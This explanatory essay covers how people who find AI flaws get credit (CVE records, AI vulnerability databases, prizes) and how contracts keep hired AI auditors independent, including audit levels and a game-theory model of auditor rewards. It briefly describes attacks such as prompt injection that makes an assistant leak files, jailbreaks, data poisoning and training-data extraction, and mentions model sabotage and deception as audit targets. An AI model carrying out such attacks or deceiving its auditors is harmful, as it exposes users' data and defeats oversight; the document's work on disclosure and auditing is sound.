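The CVE list gives people who find software flaws something they can put on a résumé. Each record has a permanent number, describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, and can credit the people who helped. One record, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and developing software. It credits "joaxcar" and links to that person's HackerOne profile. A finder can build a reputation this way under a pseudonym and still prove to an employer that the profile is theirs.

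Employers that hire people to test software often treat a list of CVE records as evidence of skill, and some mention it in job advertisements. They can look up each record in minutes. The software's maker has often assigned the CVE number itself, which means it acknowledged the flaw. But a number does not always show this, because other organizations can sometimes assign one over the maker's objections.

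Nobody seems to have measured how much these records help people get hired. Reputation mattered little to the bounty hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study, but it probably matters more to a student looking for a first job.

### Which AI flaws can get a CVE number

The CVE list is for security flaws in products, but many AI flaws are unrelated to security or hard to tie to a particular product. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that the weakness usually lies in the application around a model. For example, when someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of questions, NVIDIA blames the service for allowing unlimited questions or revealing too much in its answers. NVIDIA also develops models, so this view suits it, but the CVE program's AI working group agrees that most problems arise in applications, according to CVE Board minutes.

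| AI flaw | Can it get a CVE number? |
|---|---|
| A model file runs an attacker's code when someone opens it | Yes, as an ordinary software flaw |
| Hidden text makes an AI assistant leak a user's files | Often, if the application failed to guard against it |
| Someone copies a model by questioning it | Possibly, for the service that allowed it |
| An attacker plants harmful examples in the training data | Unclear; NVIDIA calls this a gray area |
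| A chatbot reveals personal data from its training text | Doubtful |
| A jailbreak produces forbidden answers | Usually not |
| A chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of people | No, because this isn't a security flaw |

The hypothetical student could argue that revealing a stranger's address breaks confidentiality, one of the main things security is supposed to protect. A company could reply that the model was working normally and that the fault lies in its training data. The CERT Coordination Center can assign a number itself, so the student should ask for one but not rely on getting it.

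The CVE records so far mostly concern applications. The security firm Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counted 50 linked to Anthropic's Claude, all in tools built around the model, such as its coding assistant. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 19 records in the prompt-injection category by mid-October 2026, although the CVE list grows by tens of thousands of records a year. The true number of prompt-injection flaws is probably higher, because some may be in other categories. MITRE, which runs the list, says it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

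Companies' own rules add to the gap, because many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products and are unlikely to number a flaw if they don't accept reports about it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, an earlier account of their study of 264 AI vendors, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that policies generally accepted flaws in data access and permissions but frequently excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

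### Other public records for AI flaws

Databases made for AI accept more kinds of flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database covers security, ethical and performance problems. Each entry gets its own number and can credit the finder. This database would suit someone who found that chatbots gave worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names. The AI Incident Database numbers events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and lists the people who submitted reports.

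These entries are public and easy to cite, but few employers know what they mean. A university could list them beside CVE records in its guidance for job applicants. In the meantime, the student could put a redacted report in an online archive that assigns permanent identifiers, so other researchers can cite it like a paper.

### Prizes, paid posts and fellowships

On 1 December 2026 the Einstein Foundation Berlin (2026) awarded €100,000 to the Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch. Awards like this give critical work some prestige and help pay for it, but they tend to go to people and organizations that are already well known, so a young finder can't plan a career around winning one.

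The Center for Scientific Integrity gives its Ctrl-Z Award to scientists who correct their own published work. One of the first winners had discovered errors in a paper as a doctoral student (Center for Scientific Integrity, 2026). A similar prize could go to an AI company that disclosed a serious flaw in its own product before anyone forced it to.

Paid posts help finders more because they give them time. In June 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) took on two "Sleuths in Residence" for a year each, funded by a single donor. The Center for Scientific Integrity also received $900,000 from the charity Open Philanthropy to look for errors in medical research that affects people's health. The center also funds fellowships, but for local journalists who report on misconduct.

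A one-year post is only a short break from an ordinary career, and a program with one donor can end when that donor loses interest. Stuart Buck, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for better research funding, suggests spending 0.1% of US federal research budgets on detecting fraud, checking data and repeating studies. For the National Institutes of Health, which has a budget of nearly $50 billion, that would be almost $50 million a year, enough for several hundred permanent jobs.

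There is little evidence on whether any of this recruits more finders or keeps them going. Paid posts are the most plausible way to do so, because a full-time post provides about 1,600 working hours a year. At 20 hours per retraction, that would be enough for 80, though few people are as quick as Yang. Some sleuths worry about becoming employees. Sholto David, who won a share of the Dana-Farber settlement, asked whether it was wise to impose the "failed and stodgy structures of academia" on a field that had come so far on its own.

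### Papers, hiring and promotion

Computer security conferences regularly publish new attacks, which gives people who test AI systems one advantage over research sleuths. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues turned their extraction of ChatGPT's training data into an influential paper. The student would need more than one prompt and a few screenshots to do the same, but might have a paper if they could explain why the prompt works on three companies' models, and show how often it works and which defenses stop it.

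Critical findings about other people's research are harder to publish. Since 2018 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has invited people, many of them students, to check published results, and it has arranged for journals to publish the best reports. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. This would give a careful critic the same kind of publication as the original researchers. Conferences could also open the track to tests of commercial products, since far more people use the products than read the papers.

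Universities could also give credit for more kinds of work. In 2022 a European coalition on research assessment drew up an agreement that commits signatories to valuing a wider range of work than papers. Each institution still decides what that means, so a hiring committee at one that signed could keep judging applicants by their citations. A clearer rule would let applicants for jobs and promotions list corrections, retractions and confirmed flaws as contributions to research.

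Smaller forms of recognition don't always change behavior. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began putting badges on papers whose authors shared their data. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues found that the share of its papers with open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015. But a randomized trial at *BMJ Open*, published in 2020, found no clear effect from offering badges. Posting a data file also takes far less effort than spending months testing an AI system, so a university that wants more of this testing will probably have to reward it with jobs and promotions.

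### Credit that rewards numbers or drama

If employers count findings, people will produce more of them, including trivial ones. AI has made this much easier, as the flood of reports to curl showed. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find, but it tells them not to number findings with no practical importance for security.

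Two invented finders show how much depends on what an employer counts:

| | Finder A | Finder B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 40 | 2 |
| Flaws that someone else confirmed | 10 | 2 |
| Serious flaws confirmed | 0 | 2 |
| Share of reports confirmed | 25% | 100% |

Finder A ranks higher by number of reports or confirmed flaws, but Finder B has done more good and wasted less of other people's time. An employer could avoid this problem by asking each applicant for their three best findings. The US National Institutes of Health does something similar by letting grant applicants describe at most five contributions to science.

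Severity ratings help separate serious flaws from trivial ones. Software flaws have a standard scale from 0 to 10, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too. But a scale can also encourage exaggeration, since finders gain from high scores. Critics already accuse sleuths of exaggerating small errors. A coordinator, rather than the finder or the company, should therefore set the rating, based on how often the flaw occurs and how much harm it could cause.

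Having others confirm findings is a better safeguard against invention or exaggeration, but checking someone else's work is even less rewarding than finding a flaw. CVE records partly address this because they can credit people for analyzing a flaw or checking a fix, as well as for finding the flaw. AI databases should do the same. They should also show when a finder has withdrawn a mistaken report, and employers should treat a prompt withdrawal as a sign of care.

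The student's résumé could then include an entry like this:

> The finder discovered a prompt that made three companies' chatbots reveal personal data. On one of them, it worked in 30 of 200 attempts. A coordinator confirmed the leak and rated it serious. Two companies have blocked the prompt.

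## Hiring outside auditors without controlling them

Suppose one of the three companies reads this résumé and hires the student to audit its next chatbot. The student no longer has to worry about breaking the terms of service and can see far more than prompts and answers. But the company now pays the student's fee, controls access to the model and may decide what the public learns about it. A good contract can limit that control, and so can having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

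### What a hired auditor gains and loses

As a hired auditor, the student could search the training text for other people's addresses, test the chatbot without its filters, and check whether a fix had removed the leak or only blocked one prompt. An ordinary account allows none of this. But the contract would cover only one company. The student tested three chatbots uninvited and could warn all three developers, whereas a confidentiality clause could prevent an auditor from telling the other two that they had the same problem.

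Auditors also have few possible clients, so losing one is serious. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to do their work, and often get only days. Most work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so the public can't see what the company put off limits.

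Raji and colleagues describe two audits of hiring software in which the client had a lot of control. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. The auditors reviewed HireVue's documents on one assessment but did not independently test its data or models. HireVue managed the publicity and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results. Pymetrics, a competitor, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. The findings may have been correct, but readers could not tell whether the companies had steered the auditors away from worse problems.

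### Six contract terms that decide independence

The strong versions below combine proposals from both papers with rules from financial auditing.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | The company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew | An oversight body assigns an accredited auditor, and a common fund pays a fixed fee |
| What the auditor may examine | Only the systems and documents the company lists | Anything relevant to the risks under review, with every refusal noted in the report |
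| Editing the report | The company approves the final text | The company can point out factual errors and add a reply, but the auditor decides what to change |
| Publication | Only with the company's consent | A public summary by a fixed date, plus the right to warn regulators and other affected developers at any time |
| Liability | The auditor pays for any loss the company blames on the report | The company gives up claims over honest findings but can still sue over leaked secrets or careless work |
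| Dismissal | The company can end the contract at any time, without giving reasons | The company pays the full fee and explains the dismissal publicly, and the auditor can respond |

The strongest evidence is on who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the economists assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because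 the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone, so an AI audit fund should also include repeat checks.

An auditor that sells other services to the same client has a further conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep the two kinds of work strictly apart and to avoid depending on any single client. Other industries often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply in AI, because a firm that earned equal fees from only six developers would get nearly 17% of its income from each.

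The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. But the platform still pays for the audit and picks the auditor. The time limit makes sense because auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits cited by Raji and colleagues. Auditors also learn from experience with a client, though, so a new one should get the previous auditor's working papers.

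A company can also get a favorable report by limiting what the auditor examines. Developers run many versions of their models at once, including some that only their own staff use. An audit could correctly find that the public chatbot was well controlled but miss a riskier internal model. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the audit as they learn more. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

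The two papers differ on publication. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Raji and colleagues want every audit entered in a register, with summaries available to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. The register is better because it makes a bad result harder to hide.

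Liability matters because auditors are usually much smaller than their clients. An auditor might earn $500,000 for an honest report that reduces the client's market value by billions of dollars. If the client could sue over that loss, sensible auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. But complete immunity would remove a reason to be careful and could leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend protecting auditors only if they follow established good practice.

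When an American public company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose the dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over its accounts. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that description. Contracts for AI audits should copy this rule. Without it, a company could promise generous access and publication rights, then dismiss the auditor the day before the report was due.

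### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of prompting to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit so that readers know how much confidence to place in a result.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
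| 2. Moderate | Months; some of the model's internal workings, test logs and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

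The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult to reach and level 4 looked infeasible. The paper calls the cost estimates highly uncertain. Many of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit if companies had to hire more auditors.

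The levels make it harder to oversell a result. An auditor at level 1 relies heavily on what the company's staff report, so it might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular danger. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and also checks that the model under review is the one customers use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did an early level 1 audit. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, including an unredacted version of the report, so it could judge whether the company had good reasons for what it removed.

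An auditor with deep access could leak the company's trade secrets or lose a copy of its model. The paper suggests that auditors work on monitored laptops or at the company's offices, with different people seeing different secrets. The company should be unable to watch the tests, and it shouldn't train its models on the auditor's questions without permission. Otherwise a later model might pass only because it had seen the questions. Researchers have tried computing methods that protect both sides, but only on small systems.

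The paper formally recommends legal protection for auditors and good-faith researchers, as well as protection against losing their accounts. Its glossary also describes protection for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, report it promptly and correct it. They could face a reduced penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. It generally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it and meets other conditions, but it can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rules.

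Protection from liability gives a company a reason to look for its own faults, but Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad immunity in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. A government that eases liability for AI companies should therefore require proof that they have fixed the faults, and should never reduce what they owe to people they have harmed.

### A system that admits outsiders

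Raji and colleagues focus on the people an AI system might harm. They compared 13 existing audit systems, in fields from organic food to nursing homes. Six of the ten they classed as third-party let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as long as the auditor was accredited. They argue that a third-party audit may be no better than a company auditing itself if the company also controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the audit.

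Under their proposal:

- a national system would collect complaints about AI systems, so that auditors could concentrate on products with repeated problems;
- an oversight board would vet auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline those who broke them;
- the board or a regulator would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the fee;
- journalists, law firms and public interest groups could qualify as auditors, as well as academics and specialist companies;
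- auditors would get controlled access to the system, for example through a special connection that let them test a model without copying it.

Complaint counts can mislead because some people are less likely to complain. The paper notes that residents of poorer and minority neighborhoods complain less to city hotlines about problems such as damaged streets. A board that relied only on complaint counts could overlook an AI system that harmed the same people.

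Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body for auditors, but they don't choose a way to pay them. They ask for urgent research into alternatives and would require payment from another source only at the two highest levels. This is too cautious, given the evidence from Gujarat. Level 2 audits of six leading developers would cost around $6 million in total, so money isn't the obstacle either. But their plan is better suited to examining secret models and internal decisions, which few newspapers could do alone. An oversight board could pair a technical firm with a group that represents people the system affects, and let both choose the questions.

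### Why rewarding auditors for catching violations can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it makes sense for a government to pay auditors for every unsafe company they catch. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behavior spreads when people copy others who are doing better. The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' rewards and makes every company use an auditor.

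Auditors move first, choosing whether to be careful or careless. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. Careful auditing requires better tools and staff, so without a reward a careful auditor loses 1 unit of money and a careless one breaks even.

The companies are racing to release a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If an auditor catches a company skipping safety work, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Each company knows what kind of auditor it has before it acts, and can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a careful auditor.

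Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying auditors. Under "adversarial incentives", an auditor gets a bounty only for catching unsafe behavior. Under "vigilant incentives", every auditor gets a fee, but the government takes it back if it discovers unsafe behavior that the auditor missed. The paper's formulas give these average earnings when either reward is worth 1.2 units:

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Refundable fee: careful auditor | Refundable fee: careless auditor |
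|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Where careful auditing is a strong enough deterrent, a company does best by being safe only when its auditor is careful. If auditors are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a careful auditor then has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit. Auditors stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. With a bounty of 2.4 units, a careful auditor would earn 0.44 units if companies were always unsafe, but companies would start behaving safely once they saw that the auditor was careful, and the auditor would have no bounty to collect.

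The refundable fee works better because it pays auditors for preventing unsafe behavior as well as for catching it. If companies are safe only under a careful auditor, the careful auditor keeps the fee and makes a small profit, while the careless one returns it. The fee must exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 unit here. But if companies have become safe under any auditor, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one, so auditors can become careless until unsafe behavior returns. The scheme can also slow down companies doing low-risk work.

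These results depend on several assumptions:

- companies can judge an auditor's quality before they act, but the government can't;
- careful auditing earns less than careless auditing unless the government pays for it;
- careless auditors detect nothing, although the paper finds that the scheme still works, less strongly, if the gap in detection is smaller;
- the government can force companies to use auditors, and can sometimes discover what an auditor missed.

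The model assumes that a company can judge its auditor's quality better than the government can. This is plausible, because the company works with the auditor every day, though accreditation and repeat checks could weaken the assumption by showing the government which auditors do good work. The model doesn't prove that real auditors would behave as it predicts, but it gives a good reason not to judge them by the number of violations they find. A reputation score based on that number would act like a bounty and could tempt auditors to exaggerate.

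### What companies and governments have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials from the president's AI task force later met the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

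A deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't protect the auditor. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with every weak term in the table above. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, it should start with the rules for selecting auditors, publishing their findings and dismissing them, because a company that controls all three can make an auditor's deep access useless to the public.

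California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and publish their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Protecting evaluators would be a good start, since the law's whistleblower rules do not cover them.

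The EU offers the most direct protection. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must get independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

For models already on the market, the code requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access. Signatories must not sue these evaluators or cut off their access over their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as private data and disclosure. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections come close to the legal and technical safe harbors that researchers have asked for. But they don't guarantee a hired auditor's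 fee or prevent a company from choosing a friendlier auditor next time, and they don't cover evaluators outside the program.

### Whether hired audits make uninvited testing unnecessary

A company that pays for a thorough audit may question why it should also let strangers attack its chatbot. Its auditors see more, keep dangerous details secret and have agreed to rules. For a model that only the company's staff can use, hired auditors may be the only outsiders able to test it. They are also a better choice for tests that could produce instructions for a biological weapon.

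There are too few outside auditors to replace everyone else who finds flaws. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on specialized safety evaluations of leading AI systems. The audits they propose focus on large-scale harm, so an auditor might never check whether a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names. A system can also change within days of an audit, while its users keep finding new problems at no cost to the company.

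Special access is also unsuitable for some tests. A tester needs ordinary accounts to learn whether a company notices someone spreading a harmful project across several of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for researchers who have to break the terms of service to run such tests.

Uninvited testers also check the auditors' work. The refundable fee in the game model works only if somebody discovers what an auditor missed. Suppose an auditor had approved a chatbot's privacy safeguards and the student found the leak a month later. The government could take back the fee if a careful auditor should have caught the leak. If companies could shut out uninvited testers, the government would have to find such failures itself or wait for someone to get hurt.

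A company should also give its auditor every flaw report it received from outsiders in the past year, including those it rejected or never answered, and the auditor should retest a random sample. If the company had dismissed the student's report as invalid, the auditor could run the prompt a few hundred times on the original version of the model and publish the leak rate.
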